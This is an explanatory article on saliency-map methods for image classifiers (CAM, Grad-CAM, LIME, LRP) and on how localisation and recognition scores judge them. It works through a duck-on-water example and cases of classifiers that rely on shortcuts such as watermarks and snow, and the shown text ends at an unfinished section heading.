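# Explaining image classifiers: what makes sense to people and what localisation and recognition scores measure

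## How a heatmap explanation is made and what it is judged by

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "duck", "hen" or "fire engine". Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit the labels on a large set of pictures, rather than by writing rules for recognising a duck. The trained classifier can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from its internal numbers why it classified a particular picture as a duck.

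The usual way to explain a single decision is a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance to the classifier's output. There are many ways to compute these maps and little agreement on how to judge their quality. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on class activation maps, one family of these methods, and found that researchers often evaluate the maps with different protocols. This family is the best place to start because its simplest version takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

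### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Researchers devised class activation maps for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process this grid in layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, say 3 by 3, that the network slides across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the block by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The results form a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image one learned pattern appears. Early layers respond to patterns such as edges, and later layers, which take earlier feature maps as input, can respond to combinations, such as an eye next to a beak.

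This process preserves location because a filter uses the same weights everywhere and takes in only nearby numbers. If the duck moves to the left of the picture, the response to its beak moves left too. Location becomes less precise in deeper layers because the network merges neighbouring positions. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells each, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). If the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

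Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe taking the explanation from the last convolutional layer as a compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Deep feature maps respond to meaningful things such as object parts, but the fully connected layers that follow in many networks combine all positions and lose spatial information. When they used earlier, finer convolutional layers instead, the heatmaps got steadily worse.

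At the end of the network comes the class score. The raw score for class $c$, or logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}.$$

"Class score" can mean either quantity, and the difference matters more than it may seem. Class activation maps explain the logit.

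### The class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that have a very simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map over all its cells, which leaves one number per map. Engineers call this global average pooling. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the products. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. The logit is

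$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

Everything here is a sum, so the order makes no difference, and one can add up over the feature maps first:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM). Each cell holds the weighted sum of whatever patterns the network found at that position, and the class score is the average over the cells. Every position therefore has its own share of the score, and the shares add up exactly. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum, which changes only the factor $1/Z$. They also set to zero the constant that a linear layer normally adds, since it had little effect on accuracy.)

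On the coarse grid, then, CAM only rearranges the classifier's own computation, without approximation. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) note in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that the network can even be built with the weighted sum before the average. The classifier stays mathematically the same, and it produces the map for every class as an intermediate result.

The drawback was that few networks of the time ended this way. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers of three well-known classifiers with the simple ending, then train the networks further on 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They also removed some convolutional layers to get finer grids, of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. In most cases these changes lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The finer grid made the maps better at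 locating objects. With five guesses allowed per picture, the rebuilt GoogLeNet failed to locate the object in 43.0% of pictures, against 49.3% for the original with its 7 by 7 grid, even though the original was the better classifier.

Each map is specific to one class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. When Zhou and colleagues mapped actions, the map for "brushing teeth" covered the toothbrush and not the person. The toothbrush is reasonable evidence for the action, but a viewer might have pointed somewhere else.

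### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to rebuild the network. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, replaces the weights of the linear layer with averaged gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score rises when the value in one cell of a feature map rises by a tiny amount. The method averages these rates over all the cells of a feature map, uses the average as that map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps as before:

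$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right).$$

In a network with the simple ending, raising one cell by 1 raises the average by $1/Z$ and the score by $w_k^c / Z$. Every gradient is therefore $w_k^c / Z$, and so is their average. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is then the CAM divided by $Z$, and rescaling the map for display removes this factor.

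If the layers after the feature maps are not linear, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the picture. The weights are then a linear approximation to the rest of the network, and the cells need not add up to the score. Averaging the gradients also loses information, since a pattern that raises the class score in one corner and lowers it in another can end up with a weight near zero. Much of the later work proposes other ways to choose the weights. Eshghi and colleagues list, among others, Score-CAM, which masks the picture with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as the weight, and LayerCAM, which keeps the positive gradients separate for each position.

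The ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to keep only the regions that raise the class's score, because they thought negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. Mucsányi and colleagues find the step puzzling, because the usual rescaling of a CAM drops the negative values anyway. Either way, a region that lowered the score looks the same on the map as one that had no effect.

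### From the coarse grid to the picture

A heatmap of 7 by 7 cells must be enlarged to cover a photograph. The standard method is bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. This produces the soft blobs seen in published heatmaps but adds no information. The values must also be scaled to a common range. Kim and colleagues describe two conventions: drop the negative values and divide by the maximum, or subtract the minimum and divide by the difference between the maximum and minimum. These steps are easy to apply to other models. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) applies a ReLU and bilinear enlargement to a 7 by 7 grid taken from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

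Enlarging the grid assumes that each cell represents the pixels beneath it, an assumption the derivation did not need. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a huge leap of trust. The pixels that can influence a cell form its receptive field, which in a deep network is far larger than the block the cell covers after enlargement. Training doesn't directly encourage cells to match the pixels beneath them either, because it corrects only the total and not the individual cells. Mucsányi and colleagues still argue for accepting the maps, partly because the receptive field moves along with the cell and partly because the maps do fairly well in tests. But they expect that CAM will most likely not work well for transformers, the networks that divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other.

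In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested the assumption directly. They picked one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, altered the picture step by step until the feature values in that cell approached zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. When they tested a 101-layer network on a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on most of the body and the surroundings. In a 34-layer face recognition network, cells depended on pixels at or near their own position, but in networks with 50 and 101 layers, the cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. The assumption clearly does not hold for every cell, but Zhang and Günther's conclusion that class activation maps are unreliable for deep networks seems a little strong for a demonstration on single pictures. The pixels an optimiser can most easily change to bring a cell's values near zero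 may also not be the ones that normally determine those values.

In a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a network to tell cats from cars after adding a white square to the top-left corner of every car picture. The network came to depend on the square, scoring 98% on test pictures with it and 63% on those without. Grad-CAM revealed this dependence, as its heatmap peaked inside the square in 100% of the marked pictures. However, the peak also fell in that corner in 92% of the unmarked pictures. Birchfield counts this in the method's favour because it reveals the shortcut even when the square is absent, but it also means that the heatmap highlighted pixels containing nothing of note.

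### A duck on the water

Take a network whose last grid has 3 by 3 cells and only two feature maps, and show it a duck on a pond. The "bird" feature map has a 4 in the centre cell and zeros elsewhere. The "water" feature map has a 2 in each of the three bottom cells. Both weights for the class "duck" are 1, because ducks in the training pictures were usually on water. Water is a background cue here, meaning anything outside the labelled object that helps to predict its class. Adding the two feature maps gives the class activation map:

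| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Centre** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The nine cells sum to 10, and their average, 10/9 or about 1.11, is the class score (a logit). Grad-CAM would weight each feature map by 1/9 and produce the same picture.

Suppose a human annotator has drawn an object box, a rectangle around the duck. It covers the centre cell and the cell above it, which contains the duck's head but is zero in both feature maps. The box holds 4 of the map's 10 units, and the water holds the other 6. The calculation is still correct, because 40% of this network's score for "duck" comes from the bird and 60% from the water.

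Those proportions describe contributions to the logit, and contributions to the probability can differ. Suppose there is a second class, "hen", with weight 1 for bird and −1 for water. Its logit is (4 − 6)/9, or −2/9, and softmax gives "duck" a probability of 79%. Setting the bird feature map to zero lowers the "duck" logit to 6/9 but leaves its probability at 79%, because the bird raised both logits equally. Setting the water feature map to zero instead lowers the probability to 50%, so the preference for "duck" over "hen" comes entirely from the water. The heatmap for "hen" shows only a spot on the bird, because the ReLU removes the negative contribution from the water that pushed the logit below zero.

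Kim and colleagues raise a related objection. Adding 1 to every cell of the map for every class leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the classifier's behaviour, unchanged. But the duck map now sums to 19, of which the box holds 6, so the box's share falls from 40% to 32%. Subtracting the minimum fixes this problem. Their broader complaint is that the number in a cell can't be described in plain words that even an expert would find easy to follow.

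A saliency map can also serve as a mask, which keeps some pixels and hides the others. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual steps: enlarge the map to the size of the picture, turn it into ones and zeros at some threshold, and multiply the picture by the result. Divided by its maximum, the duck map has a 1 in the centre and 0.5 along the bottom. A threshold of 0.4 keeps the bird and the water, and a threshold of 0.6 keeps only the bird. If hiding a block of pixels simply emptied the cell above it, the first mask would leave the logit at 10/9 and the second would cut it to 4/9. Real networks do not behave this simply. Zhang and Günther point out that black patches add sharp edges that may resemble features of some class, and that blurring may fail to remove the information.

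Researchers judge maps like this one mainly by three kinds of test. For a localisation score, they compare the map with a region that people have annotated. The duck map scores poorly because most of its mass is outside the box. For a recognition score, they mask the picture according to the map and record how the class score changes. Here the duck map does very well, since its four highlighted cells keep the full 10/9. In a user study, they test whether the map helps people with a task. This map would help someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on ponds, but it could mislead someone who takes every bright patch for part of the duck. The results can therefore conflict, and the low localisation score does not make the map unfaithful. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes, a map can correctly show what the output depended on and still be poorly localised when the classifier relies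 on context.

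## The view that a good explanation points at the object

The simplest standard for a saliency map is that it should fall on the thing the label names. A map for "duck" should cover the duck, so a map with 60% of its weight on the pond is bad. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) says it is reasonable to expect a dependable map to overlap with the target object. The paper credits its best-scoring maps with avoiding "trivial noise", but weight on the pond would not be noise if the classifier really did use the pond.

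### Why the object is a sensible target

Anyone can apply this standard at a glance, without knowing how the network works. Researchers can also compare a map with an annotated region without altering the picture or the classifier. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) points out that tests which hide pixels may give the classifier pictures unlike any in its training data, and its output on those may be unreliable.

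The annotations are also independent of the classifier. People draw them without seeing any heatmap, and a classifier trained only on class labels never receives them. If the map for "frisbee" lands on a small frisbee near the edge of a photograph, this is probably not a coincidence but a sign that the classifier has learned what frisbees look like. The argument weakens as the object gets larger and closer to the middle, because almost any map would overlap it.

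This standard has practical importance in medicine. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, heatmaps could show doctors whether a classifier relies on the same areas of an image as they do or on irrelevant ones. If a classifier reports a collapsed lung but its heatmap is strongest over a marker in the corner of the X-ray, the doctor has reason to worry even when the diagnosis is right.

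### How to score the agreement

The least demanding test is the pointing game. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an annotated object of the right class, and the final score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct class, so classification errors did not count, and they widened each annotated region by 15 pixels to be fair to coarse maps such as CAM. The duck map peaks in the centre cell, inside the object box, so it scores a hit.

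A second score uses the whole map and measures the share of its mass inside the annotated region $B$:

$$\text{mass share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in B} M(i,j)}{\sum_{(i,j)} M(i,j)}.$$

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this measure under the name "energy-based pointing game", and Arras and colleagues call it "relevance mass accuracy". The duck map's score is the 40% from the earlier example.

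Mass share depends heavily on the size of the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* therefore also reports the lift, which is the mass share divided by the fraction of the picture covered by the region. A uniform map has a lift of 1. The duck's box covers two of nine cells and has a mass share of 0.4, so its lift is 0.4 ÷ (2/9), or 1.8. The correction can reverse a comparison. The paper's multi-layer maps had a higher median mass share on everyday photographs (78.3%) than on brain scans with tiny tumours (4.8%), but a lower median lift (1.71 on the photographs and 2.31 on the scans).

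Intersection over union (IoU) asks whether the map covers the object and nothing else. It first applies a threshold to get a highlighted region $H$, then divides the area that $H$ and $B$ share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H \cup B|}.$$

Thresholding the duck map at half its maximum leaves four cells: the centre and the bottom row. One of them is in the two-cell box, and together the two regions cover five cells, so the IoU is 0.2. The map therefore fails on overlap, where the usual pass mark is 0.5, even though it passes the pointing game. Raising the threshold to 0.6 of the maximum leaves only the centre cell and increases the IoU to 0.5, with no change to the map or the classifier.

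The official ImageNet score also requires the right class. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a program makes five guesses per picture, each with a class and a box. It succeeds if at least one guess has the right class and a box whose IoU with an annotated object is above 0.5. Researchers usually turn a heatmap into a box by applying a threshold and drawing the tightest rectangle around the cells above it. With a threshold of half the maximum, the duck map gives a six-cell rectangle that shares one cell with the object box, so the IoU is 1/7. This rectangle would fail even if "duck" were the network's first guess.

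This score combines naming an object with locating it, so a program can fail by misnaming an object that it located perfectly. Zhou and colleagues' error rates include such cases. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) recommends measuring localisation alone, with the class given. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), also warns against using one fixed threshold for all heatmaps, since the best value depends on the data and the network. It averages results over pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

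Any single pass mark hides differences in how closely predictions match the object. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that an IoU of 1% and one of 49.9% both count as failures at a threshold of 0.5. A pass mark can also overstate success. In the paper's example, a method passed on 98.45% of pictures in a bird collection, which makes the task look solved, but its average IoU was only 73.12%.

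### Different scores favour different maps

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, which traces a class score back through the network's positive connections. The plain version highlights whatever supports "elephant". The contrastive version subtracts the support for "not elephant", which leaves mainly the most distinctive parts. This makes its maps better for pointing at the elephant but worse for drawing a box around it. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, the contrastive version scored 85.1%, against 79.3% for the plain version and 80.8% for CAM. In drawing boxes on ImageNet, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of pictures and the plain version on 38.7%.

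*SVD-Fusion CAM* reports the same pattern. On PASCAL VOC 2012, its multi-layer maps had the highest pointing accuracy of ten variants, at 94.7%, but an average IoU of 26.1%. Grad-CAM++, which builds on Grad-CAM, pointed correctly in 88.2% of pictures and had the best IoU, at 42.8%. The annotated objects filled 44.4% of the picture on average, which favours broad maps. Highlighting the entire picture would have given an average IoU of 44.4%, higher than any of the ten variants. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the multi-layer maps also had the best IoU.

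The pointing game has its own weakness because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on VOC 2007, so CAM's 80.8% is less impressive than it looks. On their harder subset, in which the object filled less than a quarter of the picture and something from another category was also present, the centre scored 42.6% and CAM 61.9%, a much more convincing margin. The duck sits in the centre cell, so hitting it is not evidence that the map is good.

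### Heatmaps against radiologists

It is hard to know what score to hope for on photographs. For chest X-rays, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta supplied a human reference point in October 2022. Harvard Medical School described their study as a sign that heatmaps may not be ready for prime time. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and their outlines served as the ground truth. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so the team could score people and heatmaps in the same way.

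They tested seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a CNN, did best overall, but its hit rate in the pointing game was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and its IoU was 24.0% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and was generally larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The team suspected that Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse, since its 14 by 14 cells had to cover X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide.

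Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The classifier scored 0.969 at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the heatmap's peak landed on them only 35.5% of the time. The radiologists also disagreed among themselves about outlines. Their average IoU was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the heatmaps matched the ground truth better than the second group of radiologists did. An IoU of 1 is therefore not a realistic target, and the pointing game may be the fairer comparison.

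*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applies this benchmark to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, and compares them with the radiologists and the Grad-CAM results. When such a model is asked where a finding is, the radiologists' outline is the right answer, but a classifier's heatmap is meant to show what influenced the classifier's output.

Newer classifiers have not closed the gap. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings from the benchmark with DenseNet-121 and for 38.1% with ViT-B/16, a transformer. The radiologists managed 88.8%. The transformer's low score fits Mucsányi and colleagues' expectation that these maps would work poorly for such networks. The study also covered findings without a radiologist benchmark, at several hospitals:

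| Hospital | Annotated findings | Hit rate, DenseNet-121 | Hit rate, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, US | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford Hospital, US | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

The NIH data were the internal test set and the others came from outside, but the differences between rows are hard to interpret because the Stanford annotations are outlines and the others are boxes. The hit rate also depends heavily on the mix of findings. For enlarged hearts at NIH, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 96.4%.

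That last number may largely reflect anatomy, because the heart is in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) describes a test for this problem that compares each predicted box with displaced copies of the same size, so that a prediction gets credit only for its position. The radiologists' boxes beat the displaced copies under every version of the test, but boxes taken from heatmaps did so for only a minority of findings. This is worse for heatmaps than the 2022 result, because it suggests that part of their modest score came from the size of the box and the consistent layout of the human chest.

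### Where the object is and what the classifier used

A low score may mean that the classifier relies on context, as with the duck, or that the map misrepresents a classifier that relies on the right region. The 2022 team recognised that their scores could not distinguish these cases, and they worried most about the second, which could lead a hospital to reject a sound classifier. Sometimes the score is low because the map's grid is too coarse. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, pituitary tumours covered on average less than one cell of the 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's peak fell on the tumour in 1.3% of scans.

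The main objection to this view is that an annotation records where the object is, and the people who draw it do not know what the classifier uses. Arras and colleagues argue that localisation scores can mislead because they depend on the assumption that the decision rests on the object alone, which nobody can ensure for real photographs. Localisation can provably fail even with a perfect classifier. IoU also requires the assumption that the classifier uses the whole object, but a beak might be enough.

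Zhang and colleagues met this difficulty but did not fully resolve it. Two of their maps are wrong by the standard of pointing at the object. Their map for "father" concentrated on the child in the picture, and they took this as a discovery about what the classifier had learned. Another map highlighted a faucet instead of a sink, and they listed it as a failure, although they gave much the same reason in both cases, that the two things often appear together.

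In the *SVD-Fusion CAM* brain scans, glioma and meningioma tumours took up similar areas, but the method's median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, which may swell and shift. The classifier may pick up on these changes outside the annotated mask. If so, the map gets a lower score for accurately showing what the classifier used. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

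### Annotating the evidence instead

One response is to annotate something closer to the evidence. Kim and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species, with attributes listed for each species and the positions of seven body parts marked. They chose 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts. The fish crow and the Brandt cormorant, for instance, differ only in the head and wing, so those parts became the target region. For each picture they computed one map per species, subtracted one from the other, and checked whether the largest differences fell on the target parts. The subtraction removes evidence that both species share, such as features that show the picture contains a bird.

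Their score was average precision, which rewards a method for ranking the target pixels above all others. CAM scored 29.6% and the best of the gradient methods 21.4%. Kim and colleagues' own method, CALM, scored 34.3%. CALM builds the location of the evidence into the network, so that each cell holds the probability that the cue was there and that the classifier recognised the right class. (A second way of training CALM scored 27.3%, below plain CAM, so the idea alone did not bring the improvement.)

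CAM did better, however, on the conventional task of locating the whole bird, averaging 61.1% over three networks to CALM's 52.5%. CALM overtook CAM, with 65.4%, only when Kim and colleagues added up its maps for all 200 species, which filled in the parts missing from each single map. A researcher who judged the original maps by whole-bird boxes would have rejected CALM, although it was better at finding the distinguishing parts.

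Using the part annotations still involves an assumption about the classifier, though a better one. The annotations are based on how the species' bodies differ, but photographs of the species can differ in other ways. A network might distinguish a cormorant from a crow by the sea behind the cormorant, and a map that correctly showed this would fail the test.

Arras and colleagues ruled out that possibility by generating the images themselves. They rendered 10,000 scenes of three to ten simple shapes, placed at random on a uniform grey surface, and used a network trained to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only the sphere shows the answer, and the background carries no information, so a network that answers reliably must be using the sphere. Mass share then comes close to measuring faithfulness. However, a method that does well on these simple scenes may do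 less well on photographs. Deciding what counts as evidence also remained difficult for questions that involve counting or comparing. For example, if the question is how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the relevant region could be the cube alone or the cube and everything to its left. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for such questions, each based on different assumptions.

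### Auditing for wanted behaviour

The objection does not apply to some uses of an explanation. An auditor deciding whether to approve a classifier may need to know only whether it used what it was supposed to use, and agreement with the object is the right measure of that. In Birchfield's experiment with the white square, Grad-CAM peaked in the corner of every marked car picture. An auditor who scored those maps against the cars would have seen that something was wrong without guessing the shortcut in advance.

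This defence works only if the map is faithful to the classifier. A method that highlighted objects regardless of the classifier would make every classifier seem to rely on the object, even one that recognises ducks by their ponds. On the brain scans in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, for example, LayerCAM had the best pointing accuracy of the existing methods, at 30.7%, although its maps were largely insensitive to the classifier's weights.

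The auditor also needs the annotator to mark everywhere that acceptable evidence could be, which may be a larger area than the tumour. Swelling around a glioma, for example, is legitimate medical evidence, and a radiologist might well want the classifier to use it.

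## The view that a good explanation shows whatever the classifier used

On this view, a map is right if it highlights whatever the classifier used to make its decision, because the map is meant to explain the classifier. In the duck example, the water contributed 60% of the logit. A map with 60% of its mass on the water is therefore correct, and one with all of its mass on the duck would be wrong even if it looked sensible. Researchers call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well a map matches what a person expects or finds convincing.

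Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue for this view in *RISE* with the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car partly by the road, a map that shows this scores lower when a researcher compares it with the box around the car. They regard localisation as a proxy for the explanation a human would give, but a classifier may work differently, for instance by using grass to detect cows.

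Mistakes are an even clearer case. One of their pictures shows only sheep, but ResNet-50 also reported a cow, so something in the picture must have raised the score for "cow". Their map for that class fell on a black sheep, and they suggest that the training pictures may have contained few black sheep. This is useful to know, but a localisation score can't measure it because there is no cow to draw a box around.

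### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a bad classifier to see whether people could detect the fault. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a linear classifier on the output of the early layers of Google's Inception network for these photographs. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

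LIME, the explanation method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys out random selections of them. It records the classifier's output for each altered copy, then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, with one weight per patch. The fit gives more importance to copies closer to the original. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can't be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely, so they require the weighted sum to match the classifier's behaviour only on pictures close to the original.

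They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures and answered again.

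Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment had no control group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the pictures twice. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was small. Still, a map confined to the husky's body would have scored well on localisation and given the students no reason to think of snow. It might also have reassured the 10 who already trusted the classifier.

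### A copyright tag on the horses

Ribeiro and colleagues planted their fault. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one that nobody had put there on purpose. (Clever Hans was a horse that supposedly could count, and researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong cue.)

They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, the collection of everyday photographs used for the pointing game. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small local patterns in each region of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Its average precision over all 20 classes was 59.99%, compared with 72.12% for the network. On horses the gap was much smaller, at 80.45% to 81.60%, so anyone looking only at the test results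 would have thought the older classifier had learned to recognise horses well.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to see what each classifier used. LRP passes the raw class score backwards through the classifier, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score. For one photograph, the network's heatmap of these shares was strongest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was strongest over a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner.

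About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut worked on both.

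Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the heatmap by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. These edits make the horse case better evidence than the husky study because they confirm the heatmap's result without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A heatmap that highlighted only the horse would have hidden the fault, as the precision figures did.

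The same classifier recognised boats by the water, much as the duck network does. It labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. In some pictures, the heatmap gave the boat negative values because the boat blocked the view of the water. A map that highlighted the boat in those pictures would have wrongly shown it as evidence for the label.

People can misread even a faithful heatmap. The neural network had its own fault, since it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that engineers add to make photographs square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps. For horses, the program found four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of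 horse riding.

Such faults occur in newer classifiers and with other kinds of images. A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, also lists medical classifiers that depend on hospital identifiers and the properties of particular scanners.

### Average drop, increase and gain

Editing pictures by hand is a good way to confirm a suspected tag but isn't practical for thousands of maps, so recognition scores automate the test.

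Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced two of these scores because they thought localisation error need not reflect what was actually responsible for a decision. They use the map as a mask without a threshold, so that bright regions stay visible and dark regions fade to black. Let $y_i$ be the classifier's probability for the class on the full picture $i$, and $o_i$ its probability on the masked picture. Over $N$ pictures, the average drop is

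$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, y_i - o_i)}{y_i}.$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. Lower is better, because a small drop means the map kept most of what the classifier needed, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues say may be the object or the context. The maximum in the formula stops a rise on one picture from cancelling a fall on another.

Sometimes the probability rises, for example because the mask has removed a distracting background. The average increase is the percentage of pictures on which this happens:

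$$\mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[o_i > y_i].$$

The two scores can rank methods differently. With VGG-16, a CNN, Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on both scores on ImageNet, with a lower average drop (36.84% versus 46.56%) and a higher average increase (17.05% versus 13.42%). On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower average drop (19.53% versus 28.54%), but Grad-CAM raised the probability in more pictures (21.43% versus 18.96%).

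Average increase counts a rise from 0.80 to 0.81 the same as a rise from 0.80 to 0.99. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, a different team from the one behind the pointing game, added a score for the size of the rise. Torres Figueroa (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models*, writes this average gain as

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, o_i - y_i)}{1 - y_i}.$$

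Average gain divides the rise in the classifier's confidence by the largest rise possible, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 is a gain of 50%. The team proposed it to complement the other two scores, partly because a map that hides almost nothing causes almost no drop in confidence. All three scores are still in use, for example in *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps.

### Scoring the duck

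The duck grid shows how background cues affect these scores. For simplicity, we use the logit (the raw class score) in place of the probability, and again assume that hiding a block of pixels empties the cell above it. Keeping only the object box cuts the logit from 10/9 to 4/9, a drop of 60%. Keeping only the rest of the picture cuts it to 6/9, a drop of 40%, so the mask that hides the duck gets the better score.

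The gap is wider when measured in probabilities. With "hen" as the only other class, removing the water cuts the probability of "duck" from 79% to 50%, while removing the bird leaves it unchanged. The relative drop is therefore 37% for the object box, which leaves out the water, and zero for the rest of the picture.

This verdict is right if the explanation is meant to be faithful to the network, which does depend mainly on water, but absurd if it is meant to point at the object, because the mask judged better contains no part of the duck.

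### Insertion and deletion

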